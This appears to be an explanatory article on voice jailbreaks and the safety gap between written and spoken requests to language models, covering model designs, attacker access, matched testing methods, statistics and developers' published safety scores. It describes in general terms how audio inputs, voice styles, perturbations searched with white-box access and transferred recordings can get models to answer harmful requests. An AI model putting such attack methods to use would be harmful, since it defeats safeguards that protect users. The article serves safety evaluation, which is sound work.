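# Voice jailbreaks and the difference in safety between text and speech in language models

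## How voice models work and what a safety gap is

A voice model is a language model that takes speech as input, whether or not it also speaks its answers. Voice models run in phone apps, smart glasses and customer-service lines. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice or dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Developers built most voice models from text models and used mainly written examples to teach them to refuse dangerous requests. A voice jailbreak is an audio input designed to make a model answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse. The text-speech safety gap is the difference between a model's rate of unsafe answers to spoken requests and its rate for the same requests in writing.

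How large that gap can get depends a good deal on how sound enters the model. A harmless question about five seconds long, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?", will serve as the example for each of the three designs now in use.

### The cascade

A cascade handles a spoken question with three programs in a row. A speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model answers the transcript as though someone had typed it, and text-to-speech software reads the answer aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. OpenAI says the drawbacks are slow, stilted replies and information lost between models.

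This arrangement keeps safety simple because none of the safeguards have to process sound. The text model receives only text, so its own safety training covers every answer. One filter can check the transcript before the text model gets it, and another can check the whole answer before the synthetic voice starts.

A cascade therefore responds as its text model would to the recogniser's transcript. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the limiting case of a voice model, in which speech is reduced to text and a jailbreak that works in writing also works aloud. Transcription errors are the exception. If the recogniser drops "never" from the question about cleaning products, the text model gets a request for a dangerous mixture and may well refuse it. A garbled harmful request can also come out harmless. The transcript leaves out the speaker's tone and apparent age,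 which prevents some kinds of attack but also means that a frightened child and a calm adult get the same answer to the same words.

### The end-to-end model

An end-to-end model processes sound directly, without first transcribing it. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes one in enough detail to trace the question through it.

The microphone delivers a waveform, a list of readings of the sound's amplitude. Qwen3.5-Omni uses 16,000 readings a second, so a five-second spoken question becomes 80,000 numbers. Software turns the list into a spectrogram, a grid that records the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The question fills about 500 columns. An audio encoder, a neural network trained on 40 million hours of audio, then condenses every 16 columns into one unit. Each unit covers 160 milliseconds, so the question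 becomes about 31 units.

The language model works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words or pieces of words, so a projector has to convert the audio units into the same form. The projector can be very small. The one in *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026), which documents a compact open voice model, is a plain two-layer network. Chen and colleagues write the result as M = (T, A), where T holds n text embeddings and A holds m audio embeddings, each a list of d numbers. The language model takes the joined sequence of n + m embeddings as its input. Text and audio are then said to share an embedding space.

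In Qwen's design, a language model called the Thinker writes an answer in text. A second network, the Talker, uses that text and the Thinker's internal representations to produce speech codes, which a renderer turns into a waveform. The team's theoretical estimate is that the larger version takes 0.435 seconds to produce its first sound. The Thinker can still be writing when the user starts to hear the answer.

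Nothing in this pipeline guarantees that a spoken request will get the refusal that the same words would get in writing. The Qwen Team started from a text model, Qwen3.5, and first kept its weights fixed while they trained the audio parts to fit it. Then they released all the weights and trained the whole on about 4 trillion tokens, almost half of them audio. Such training, as Chen and colleagues set it out, rewards the model for predicting the right text from the mixed sequence. That draws the internal representation of a spoken sentence towards the representation of the same sentence in writing, without making the two identical. Speech also brings in accent, mood and background noise, for which text training has no examples. And if a developer teaches refusals first and audio afterwards, the later training changes the same weights that produce the refusals. (Researchers who look for the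 cause inside a model often track its refusal direction, the direction in its internal activations that separates refusing from complying.)

The Qwen Team encountered a general version of this problem. After a first round of fine-tuning that included audio, they still found "a substantial gap" in quality between the model's answers to spoken queries and its answers to written ones. To address this, they trained the model to answer each spoken query with the answer it had given to the written version. The gap was in fluency, reasoning and task completion, so it is not evidence about refusals, but it does show that a model's strengths in text do not automatically carry over to speech. The same training could presumably carry refusals over to speech if the paired queries included harmful ones.

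A developer of an end-to-end model can therefore add safety measures at more points, but can also overlook more of them. The first is the training of the text model, and the next is further safety training, which can use spoken examples. Filtering the user's words requires either a transcript of the audio or a guard model (a separate classifier that checks what goes into or comes out of the main model) that accepts audio. Guard models that accept audio "remain largely unexplored", according to *OmniGuard* (2025), which proposes one. A filter can also check the Thinker's text output, but that text does not show whose voice the Talker is imitating. Qwen3.5-Omni, for example, can copy a voice from a sample. In ChatGPT, OpenAI limits its current voice models to a set of predefined voices, a safeguard with no equivalent in text chat.

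Few developers report much safety work on their speech-capable models. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 38 such models and marked only seven as having any safety alignment, whether through data filtering, training or guardrails. It found a documented safety evaluation for 11.

### The full-duplex model with a text model behind it

ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, an earlier single-model system, waited for silence before it answered, so a pause for thought or a passing noise could trigger a reply. A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. In GPT-Live, a full-duplex model that OpenAI released in July 2026, the network selects many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, traces the idea to Moshi, a 2024 model from the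 French laboratory Kyutai.

If the speaker stops halfway through the question about cleaning products, GPT-Live can wait or say "mhmm". If the question calls for a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live hands it to a text model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. GPT-Live keeps the conversation going until the result arrives, then speaks it.

The safety training of two models therefore affects a single conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company trained the voice models themselves to respond safely, while delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. When GPT-Live answers a question on its own, the larger model has no chance to refuse it. Automatic checks on both models' input and output also run during the conversation. When they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message,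 show support resources as text or end the call. OpenAI can also take action against the user's account. Speed matters more here than in a cascade because the user may already have heard the beginning of an answer when a check flags it.

In September 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to other developers, who choose the text model behind it. This can be OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra or a third party's model (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The safety evaluations in the system card used the delegation setup ChatGPT had at launch. A developer who pairs GPT-Live-1 with a different text model has built a different system and would need to test it again.

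### Systems in use in late 2026

ChatGPT has offered all three designs at once. GPT-Live is the default, but when it launched, the older Standard mode (a cascade) and Advanced Voice Mode remained available, so a test report on "ChatGPT's voice" is hard to interpret unless it names the mode. Developers can use GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model released in May 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor its sessions and can halt a conversation. Developers can also add their own guardrails.

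*Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced Google's newest voice model, Gemini 4 Live, on 2 December. The model runs in the Gemini app, in Search Live, on Samsung's smart glasses and in Google's developer interface. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026) reported that its spoken replies begin after 0.39 seconds and that developers can adjust how much it thinks before answering, a setting testers also need to record. Fortin and Schaeff (2026) presented its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Live, to developers in mid-September, together with an Extended Thinking version, in *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*. The model card for an earlier model in the line, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Google DeepMind, 2026), describes a native-audio model derived from Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers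 to the Gemini 3 Pro card for risks and mitigations.

Anthropic's Claude is harder to classify. Its voice mode ran only on Haiku, the smallest Claude model, until Anthropic added Opus and Sonnet in July 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude's voice mode is getting a lot more useful*). Before then, anyone who compared Claude's spoken answers with its typed ones might have been comparing two different models. Anthropic gave no details of the speech technology around the models when it released the update (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic оновлює голосовий режим Клода*), so the release does not show whether the voice mode is a cascade.

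Much of the independent evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Savoldi and colleagues tested five of these: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen3-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal, Voxtral and Gemma 4.

### Jailbreaks, refusals and the gap

Testers of voice models sometimes use a jailbreak to trick the model into answering a harmful request, but many make the request in plain words. The usual measure in both cases is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer.

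A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Savoldi and colleagues used a strict definition that excludes replies that open with a warning and then supply the harmful information. They eventually left refusal out of their main scoring. Part of their test consists of requests to endorse stereotypes, and the best reply is often a reasoned argument against the stereotype, which does not decline the request. The number of refusals can therefore differ from the number of safe answers, and a claim about one does not establish a claim about the other.

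Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as the one about cleaning products. Testers measure it as the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. They need this measure alongside the attack success rate because a model that refused every spoken request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

With N harmful requests, each put to the model once in writing and once in speech, the gap is a subtraction:

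text-speech safety gap = (unsafe spoken answers ÷ N) − (unsafe written answers ÷ N)

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 14 of 200 spoken requests and to 4 of the same 200 when they are written. The attack success rates are 7% for speech and 2% for text, so the safety gap is 5 percentage points. The rate for speech is also 3.5 times the rate for text. Readers need both rates to judge either comparison. A negative gap would mean that the model is safer in speech.

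It might also mean that the model could not make out the words. Savoldi and colleagues call an answer "safe by accident" when it is harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. Of the eight models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its answers were safe by accident. In the invented example, if the model had misheard 40 of the 200 spoken requests, its 14 unsafe answers would come from the 160 it understood, a rate of nearly 9%. Safety tests therefore need a comprehension check, which tests whether the model understood the request.

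### What an attacker can reach

The same model can be safe enough against one attacker but not another, depending on the access each has. Someone who calls a restaurant's automated booking line can only talk. In a phone app, the same person can usually type as well, and can split a request between speech and text. Chen and colleagues use combined speech and text access as their main threat model and audio-only access as a stricter variant. In both, the attacker can see the model's outputs but not its internal workings, which researchers call black-box access.

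An attacker who downloads a model's weights has white-box access, meaning they can compute how each small change to a recording shifts the model's output and search for changes that make it comply. Filters on the developer's servers don't apply to a downloaded copy. The levels of access are not fully separate, since an attacker who can only talk to one model may prepare recordings with the help of another. Chen and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred this way remain effective.

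Testers also differ in their access. Before GPT-Live's release, OpenAI asked red-teamers to attack the models with the system-level safeguards switched off, which let them see what training alone achieved. Outsiders test the finished product, which combines the model and its filters, and often cannot tell which of the two stopped a request.

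## How to test the same requests in writing and in speech

A matched test gives a model each request twice, once in writing and once in speech, and keeps everything else as equal as the system allows. If the model refuses a typed request but answers the same words when they are spoken, the difficulty of the request cannot explain the difference. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on two open models, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*. They used 1,400 unsafe requests, 100 in each of 14 categories, made every recording directly from the written text, and checked that the model had understood each request before scoring its answer.

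### Choosing the requests

Most testers borrow harmful requests from existing written collections. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) started from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts. SALMONN, one of the nine models they tested, refused 72% of the harmful single-language spoken requests but also 61.8% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished the two sets.

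Aloufi and colleagues left out requests whose harmful intent was ambiguous or only implied. This makes the answers easier to judge, but it excludes requests whose harm depends on context or tone, where speech might matter most. Public collections of requests may also exaggerate the gap between writing and speech. If a developer used the written versions in safety training, the model would probably give fewer harmful answers to those particular requests in writing. Testing a few dozen newly written requests gives a rough check for this.

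Some written requests make no sense when read aloud. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the examples of equations, code, and text that relies on white space or symbols for its layout. OpenAI avoided or reworked such items when it converted its written tests to speech. A tester who does either has to make the same change to the written set. If the recording uses the words "x squared", the typed version should too, so that the test doesn't also compare two wordings. Leaving these items out also limits what the test can show. A test without code gives no evidence about requests to fix or extend malicious code, which a phone app user may still be able to make by pasting the code and talking about it.

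### Making the recordings

Synthetic speech is cheap, and it holds the voice constant. Aloufi and colleagues chose it because natural recordings mix the speaker's identity, accent and emotion with the recording conditions, which makes it impossible to tell which of them changed the answer. But users do not sound like text-to-speech software. OpenAI acknowledged that its synthetic test speech might miss intonation, background noise and people talking over one another, and that an apparent mistake by the model could be a mistake in the synthesis. Synthesis can also make speech look slightly safer than it is. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) resynthesised single turns of harmless dialogues, with the words unchanged, and found that automatic judges' safety scores rose by 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

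Human recordings avoid these problems but cost much more, because somebody has to read hundreds of harmful requests aloud. They are rare in voice research generally. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, found real human speech in only five of the 21 benchmarks that measure whether an agent completes a task. A cheaper compromise is to synthesise the full set and have people record part of it. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, had three speakers each read the same 20 requests. That is too few recordings to measure a gap of two or three points, but probably enough to reveal a large difference in how models treat human and synthetic voices.

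The recordings need checking before any model receives them. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, ran a speech recogniser over their synthetic speech and compared the transcripts with the original text. The transcripts matched exactly in 98.4% of cases, and the team corrected the rest. Qian and Li began with 100 requests and dropped five: three because the transcript differed too much from the script, one because the sound was poor, and one because it was a duplicate. They also evened out the loudness of the recordings.

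But speech recognisers also make mistakes. Ceccatelli and colleagues measured a word error rate of 7.2% on French recordings that a native speaker had verified, so listening to the recordings that the software flags is better than discarding them automatically. An average error rate can also hide a single important error, such as a dropped "never".

Using one voice throughout gives the cleanest comparison between writing and speech, but only for that voice. Aloufi and colleagues used a neutral female voice with an American accent throughout their safety test. Using several voices represents the public better, but if each voice reads different requests, a difference between voices may only reflect a difference between requests. Qian and Li had a similar problem because one of their six styles of delivery required a second speaker. They could not separate the effect of the style from that of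 the voice, so they reported their totals with and without that style.

Testers can use one voice for the main comparison, then repeat every request in several other voices and report the results for each voice separately. Pooling the voices is a mistake because counting a request as unsafe when any of five voices gets an unsafe answer gives speech five chances to fail and writing only one.

### Keeping the rest equal

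The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, should be the same for written and spoken requests. Ceccatelli and colleagues wanted one system prompt for all nine models, but Voxtral does not natively support system prompts, so they put the instruction before the user's request as text. Audio Flamingo 3 described the recordings instead of answering the requests, so they had it transcribe each request first and then answer from the transcript, which effectively made it a cascade. Both workarounds are reasonable, but readers who do not know about the second will mistake a cascade's result for one from direct listening.

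Each request should start a new conversation or follow the same earlier turns. Testers should report any typed instruction that accompanies a recording; Pan and colleagues treat speech alone and speech with text as different conditions. The model version, sampling settings, amount of thinking and maximum answer length should also match. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that rewrite a request in another script, notes that answer length can change attack success rates by up to 30 points. A voice product that keeps its answers short may look safer than the same model in a chat window only because it stops before the harmful part.

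Live services often hide their sampling settings. In that case, a tester can run each item several times in both writing and speech and record how often each outcome occurs. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) similarly ran each of its clips 20 times on commercial systems.

Testers with access to both must also choose between testing the model alone and testing the whole product. For GPT-4o, outside red-teamers used an internal tool for three phases and the iPhone app for the fourth. A developer interface gives testers more control over the prompt and settings, while in the app they get the model as users do, with any hidden instructions in place. But typed and spoken chat in one app can run on different models, as they could in Claude until July 2026.

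The log should record model refusals, filter blocks and empty replies separately. Ceccatelli and colleagues followed JailbreakBench in counting empty replies as refusals, which makes sense when a recording is submitted as a file. On a live connection, however, an empty reply may mean that the audio never arrived or that the model is waiting for the speaker to continue.

### Checking that the model understood

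The simplest way to check whether a model understood a request is to judge from its answer. Aloufi and colleagues had a judge model decide whether the request and the answer were meaningfully related. Their instructions let a refusal count as understanding, so a stock refusal such as "I can't help with that", which is common in such a test, may pass even if the tested model caught only one alarming word.

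Pan and colleagues avoided the problem with a separate, harmless probe. They asked the model to describe what it perceived in the input, and five language models compared the description with the original text. Their conditional attack success rate uses only the items that passed:

conditional attack success rate = unsafe answers to understood requests ÷ understood requests

The probe can give misleading results because a cautious model may decline to repeat a harmful request that it heard correctly, and a model can repeat words without understanding what they ask for. A model may also hear a recording correctly on one run and not on the next. *Recoverable but Unused* used tests that do not depend on the model's response, so it could measure what a model can recover from its input separately from how the model answers.

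General listening tests are a poor substitute for checking a model on the actual requests, because a model can do well on one listening test and badly on another. In the tests by Ceccatelli and colleagues, Gemma 3n scored about 94% on transcription across five languages but solved only 2.1% of spoken maths problems and gave no answer to 91% of them. SALMONN scored under 4% on transcription but picked the right topic out of seven for 54% of the recordings.

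The harmless requests provide a further control if the tester records them the same way as the harmful ones. When Ceccatelli and colleagues mixed two languages other than English in one sentence, the models' rate of compliance with harmless requests fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, and off-topic replies more than tripled. The models evidently understood less, which alone should have led to fewer unsafe answers to the harmful requests. But the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 16.4% to 20.9%, so poor comprehension can't explain the increase.

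A check needs its own control items, so that a model can't pass with a lucky guess. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash classified a crying speaker as distressed in all 20 runs, but it also classified a calm control recording as distressed in 15 of 20. Without the control, the model would have appeared to detect distress perfectly.

### Judging the answers

The simplest way to grade responses is to search for refusal phrases such as "I can't help". This method wrongly counts an answer that refuses and then complies as safe, and a harmless answer without a refusal as unsafe. Aloufi and colleagues instead used four grades: refusal, harmless response, risky response with warnings, and plainly harmful response. They counted the last two as unsafe. Of the spoken requests that Phi-4-Multimodal understood, it refused about 50%, answered about 40% harmlessly and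 about 10% unsafely. A tester who counted everything except a refusal as unsafe would have reported about 50% of responses as unsafe instead of about 10%.

A finer grading scale leaves more room for disagreement. Aloufi and colleagues compared their judge model with a human expert on 150 answers and reported 85% agreement overall, but that figure includes easier decisions about comprehension and tone. On the safety grades alone, agreement was 68%. Ceccatelli and colleagues got better agreement with three labels (refusal, off-topic reply and compliance). Their judge agreed with two human annotators about 85% of the time, close to the 86.7% agreement between the two people. It almost never confused a refusal with compliance, and most disagreements were over whether a reply was off-topic or partly compliant.

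Using several judges can keep one judge's quirks from deciding the result. Pan and colleagues used five language models as judges and sent every three-to-two split to a person. To count an attack as successful, Qian and Li required two votes out of three, one of them from a keyword classifier, and more than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of substantive content beyond any refusal. Their ranking of methods held up when they varied that threshold. In a comparison with text, though, a minimum length could make speech look safer than it is, because a short spoken answer may fall below it and still be dangerous.

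Testers can judge a voice model's answers by transcript or by sound. OpenAI scored only the text of GPT-4o's answers, except where the audio itself was the issue, as with voice cloning. Scoring the text suits a matched test because typed answers have no sound to judge. The best transcript is the text the model produced, if the system provides it. Transcribing the spoken answer with a speech recogniser can distort the results, even when the recogniser is good.

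Ivry and Watanabe measured this effect on unsafe spoken dialogues. They defined a judge's sensitivity as the average drop in its safety score from harmless to unsafe dialogues, at the severity level where the drop was smallest. With exact transcripts, a text judge built on Llama had a sensitivity of 0.457. With machine transcripts that got only about 2% of the words in unsafe turns wrong, its sensitivity fell to 0.282. They attribute the decline to the fact that very few words carry the harm, so losing one can remove the evidence.

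A judge that listens to the audio doesn't need a transcript, but it may respond to features of the speech that a tester wants it to ignore. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) compared how people and automatic judges rated the quality of speech with identical words. People preferred a happy delivery to a neutral one 40.7% of the time, while the judges preferred it 53.1% of the time on average. These ratings measured quality, not safety, but they are a reason to test an audio judge against human listeners before trusting it. The judge's instructions also need testing, because Ivry and Watanabe found that changing them could shift sensitivity by as much as 0.4.

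The judge should apply identical instructions to both sets of answers and, where possible, should not be told which were spoken. People should read every pair in which the verdict changed between writing and speech, because a few errors there can create or erase a gap. They should also read a random sample of the other pairs, because correcting only the pairs that differ can remove false differences but cannot find real ones the judge missed.

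### Comparing request by request

*JALMBench* (2025), like many benchmarks, reports each model's rates for written and spoken requests side by side. These two rates do not show how many individual requests had a different outcome in speech than in writing, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number.

In this invented example, a tester gives a model 400 harmful requests, each once in writing and once in speech. For simplicity, every answer is either a refusal or unsafe.

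| | Refused in speech | Unsafe in speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused in writing** | 372 | 16 | 388 |
| **Unsafe in writing** | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Total** | 378 | 22 | 400 |

The unsafe rate is 12/400, or 3.0%, in writing and 22/400, or 5.5%, in speech. The text-speech safety gap is 2.5 percentage points.

In 378 pairs (372 plus 6) the outcome was the same both times, so they give no hint about which form is safer. That leaves 16 requests that the model refused only in writing and 6 that it refused only in speech. If the form made no difference, each of these 22 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026)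 writes it as:

p = min{1, 2 × Pr[Binom(b + c, ½) ≤ min(b, c)]}

Here the p-value is twice the probability of six or fewer heads in 22 tosses, or about 0.052. An ordinary test that treated the answers as two unrelated groups of 400 would give about 0.08, because it would not account for both groups being answers to the same requests.

A p-value just above 0.05 does not show that the model is as safe in speech as in writing. Newcombe's method for paired proportions gives a 95% interval for the gap of roughly 0.1 to 5.1 points, so the data are compatible with almost no gap and with one twice as large as the estimate. The interval narrowly excludes zero even though the test narrowly misses 0.05, because the two use different approximations. To claim equal safety, a developer should set the largest acceptable gap in advance and then show that the whole interval lies below it. This model would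 not meet a limit of two points, because its interval extends to 5.1.

Suppose the comprehension check finds that the model misheard 40 spoken requests and gave no unsafe answers to them. The unsafe-answer rate for the spoken requests it understood is then 22/360, or 6.1%. The written results must also exclude the same 40 requests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) follows this rule when comparing English with other languages, using the same scored items in both conditions for its paired tests.

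The written rate then depends on which requests the model misheard. The six that were unsafe in both forms stay in, but some of the six that were unsafe only in writing may have been among the 40 it misheard, so the written rate lies between 6/360 (1.7%) and 12/360 (3.3%). If one of the six that were unsafe only in writing drops out, the split becomes 16 to 5 and p falls to about 0.03. If three drop out, p falls to about 0.004. Mishearing can therefore hide a gap between writing and speech as well as lower a rate. The tester should publish both sets of results, since the full 400 show what users would experience and the 360 show how well the refusals carry over to speech.

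The harmless requests need a table of the same kind, with refusal as the outcome to count.

A gap of this size is hard to detect with a small test. At the same rate of change, only five or six pairs would differ in a test of 100 requests, and even five changes all in the same direction give p = 0.06. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) had this problem when it compared audio judges with human listeners on eight clips or fewer at a time. Only two of its 48 comparisons were significant on the exact test, both with a split of eight to none.

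Perfect scores should also be reported with an interval. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) put 100 harmful requests to open models in English and Somali and used the same exact test. It usually estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the pairs, but this fails when a model refuses everything, because every resample also gives 100%. For those cases it used the Wilson interval, which runs from 96% to 100% when a model refuses all 100 requests, so the model could still answer up to 4% of similar ones.

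Counting several recordings of a request as separate evidence makes results look more certain than they are. Ivry and Watanabe made all 24,000 of their unsafe dialogues from 100 originals, so they resampled the originals to calculate their confidence intervals. Testing each category of harm separately and reporting whichever shows a gap also overstates the evidence. With 14 categories and no real difference in any of them, one category could easily reach p < 0.05 by chance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests, across its 40 paired comparisons.

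Summary scores for consistency can also mislead. Pan and colleagues scored how consistent each model's safety was across 24 kinds of input, with 1 as perfect consistency. Of the 11 models, Unified-IO2 had the highest consistency score (0.83) because it was about equally unsafe with every kind of input. Its average safety score (0.30) was the lowest.

### Counting the attempts

The invented test gave the model one chance per request in each form. A persistent user can try again. If every attempt has the same probability p of getting an unsafe answer, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is:

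1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt at an attack has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. A developer could therefore report 3% and a researcher 46% for the same model, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. For example, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack that samples many versions of a recording as successful if any version works.

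Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. An average of 3% could mean that every request has a 3% chance each time, or that 3% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case 20 attempts would still give 3%. Most models presumably fall somewhere between. Qian and Li's results for Qwen2-Audio show how far off the formula can be. Three of their six styles of delivery, used singly, got unsafe answers to 38, 35 and 32 of 95 requests. If those successes were independent, the three styles together would have got unsafe answers to about 71 requests. All six together got them to 44, because the styles largely succeeded on the same requests.

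Attempts can depend on one another in other ways. With randomness turned off, the same recording should get the same answer every time, so repeating it doesn't improve the chance of success. A user who changes approach after each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one whose account is suspended after the third attempt will succeed less often. Measuring repeated attempts directly is safer than extrapolating from a single one. A tester who allows 20 spoken attempts should also allow 20 typed ones, vary them to a similar degree, and publish the success rate after 1, 5 and 20.

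## What developers have reported about their own voice models

Developers usually describe their safety testing in a system card or model card, a report released alongside a model. Of six documents on voice models that OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published between August 2024 and September 2026, only the oldest, OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, compares safety for written and spoken requests. Two others contain safety scores for speech alone, and three contain no safety scores.

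### The one comparison of writing and speech

ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode ran on GPT-4o when it launched in 2024. OpenAI tested the model by converting its existing written safety tests to synthetic speech and scoring the answers with a rule-based classifier. "Not unsafe" is the share of answers without disallowed content, and "not over-refuse" is the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall results appear twice in the GPT-4o system card, with different values.

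| | Written requests | Spoken requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Not unsafe** (main text) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| **Not unsafe** (appendix) | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| **Not over-refuse** (main text) | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| **Not over-refuse** (appendix) | 0.89 | 0.91 |

OpenAI's two sets of results differ only slightly, but they disagree on whether GPT-4o is safer in text or in speech, so quoting only one set is incomplete. In the main text, the model gave unsafe answers to 5% of written requests and 7% of spoken ones. In the appendix, the rates are 1% and, after rounding, zero, which makes the model slightly safer in speech. OpenAI describes the same method for both sets and does not explain the discrepancy, which may come from different versions of the model or different selections of requests.

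OpenAI concluded that refusals carried over well from text to speech. Both sets of results fit that conclusion, but outsiders cannot tell how strongly they support it because OpenAI did not publish the number of requests. At rates of 5% and 7%, a comparison of two separate groups would need about 1,100 text requests and 1,100 speech requests before the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Comparing the text and speech versions of each request would probably need fewer, but OpenAI published only totals.

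The appendix does give two sets of text scores, which buyers should ask for elsewhere too. One set is for the voice-mode model when it received typed requests, and the other is for the GPT-4o model that was then answering typed chats. Comparing the spoken scores with the first set isolates the effect of speech, because the same model answers both times. Comparing them with the second shows whether switching from typing to talking changes how safe the product is, which is closer to what a customer wants to know. On both overall measures, the spoken scores were within two points of both sets of text scores. OpenAI also broke the results down into six categories of severe harm. The largest difference between the voice model's typed and spoken scores was three points, for non-violent illegal activity, where the spoken score was better.

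Good safety training may not explain all of this agreement. OpenAI doesn't describe checking whether the model understood the spoken requests, so responses to misheard requests may have counted as safe. OpenAI credits the result to post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer teaches a model how to behave. But ChatGPT also ran a moderation classifier over transcripts of what the user and the model said, and OpenAI doesn't state whether that classifier was active during the test.

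### Harder tests of speech alone

By the time it released GPT-Live in July 2026, OpenAI had written new tests based on how people use voice and on weaknesses it had seen in Advanced Voice Mode. One set came from recorded conversations that users had agreed to share. OpenAI took steps to remove personal information and built each category around cases where the older voice models "were not yet giving ideal responses".

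For the other set, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies, including kinds that users rarely make, and converted them to speech. Only this synthetic set covered hate and gore. The full-size models scored as follows on the two sets:

| Full-size models | Real prompts, Advanced Voice Mode | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
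|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The mini versions, which free users get, scored as follows:

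| Mini models | Real prompts, Advanced Voice Mode mini | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 mini | Synthetic prompts, Advanced Voice Mode mini | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
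| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.80 | 0.96 |

OpenAI does not define the scores, but they appear to be the share of answers that met its safety standard. If so, 37% of the older model's answers to synthetic prompts about illicit behaviour failed to meet the standard, compared with 3% of GPT-Live-1's.

Some of the improvement probably comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a different tenth of all requests. If a tester gives both models only the requests that the first one failed on, the first will score close to zero and the second about 0.9. OpenAI's selection was much milder, since the older model still scored 0.96 on real prompts about sexual content, but it still favours the newer model. OpenAI also warns that the scores do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

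That bias makes it more notable that GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on real prompts about emotional reliance, below the older model's 0.88. OpenAI says the drop is not statistically significant. A drop of this size from 0.88 would normally reach significance with about 270 prompts, so the category probably had fewer, and a real decline remains possible. On synthetic prompts in the same category, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. Similarly, the mental health score did not change on real prompts but rose from 0.57 to 0.84 on synthetic ones.

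OpenAI says that the real prompts more often include ambiguous context, long histories and persistent attempts to steer the model, and that failures on them can be subtler and less severe. A company that plans to offer long personal conversations should probably give the real prompts more weight.

OpenAI writes that it transcribed the recordings of real prompts, generated the model's response and evaluated that response, but this does not make clear whether the models received the recordings or the transcripts. If they received transcripts, the scores for real prompts measure how voice models respond to written words and provide no evidence about accent, tone or noise. For the synthetic prompts, OpenAI states that it used speech as the input.

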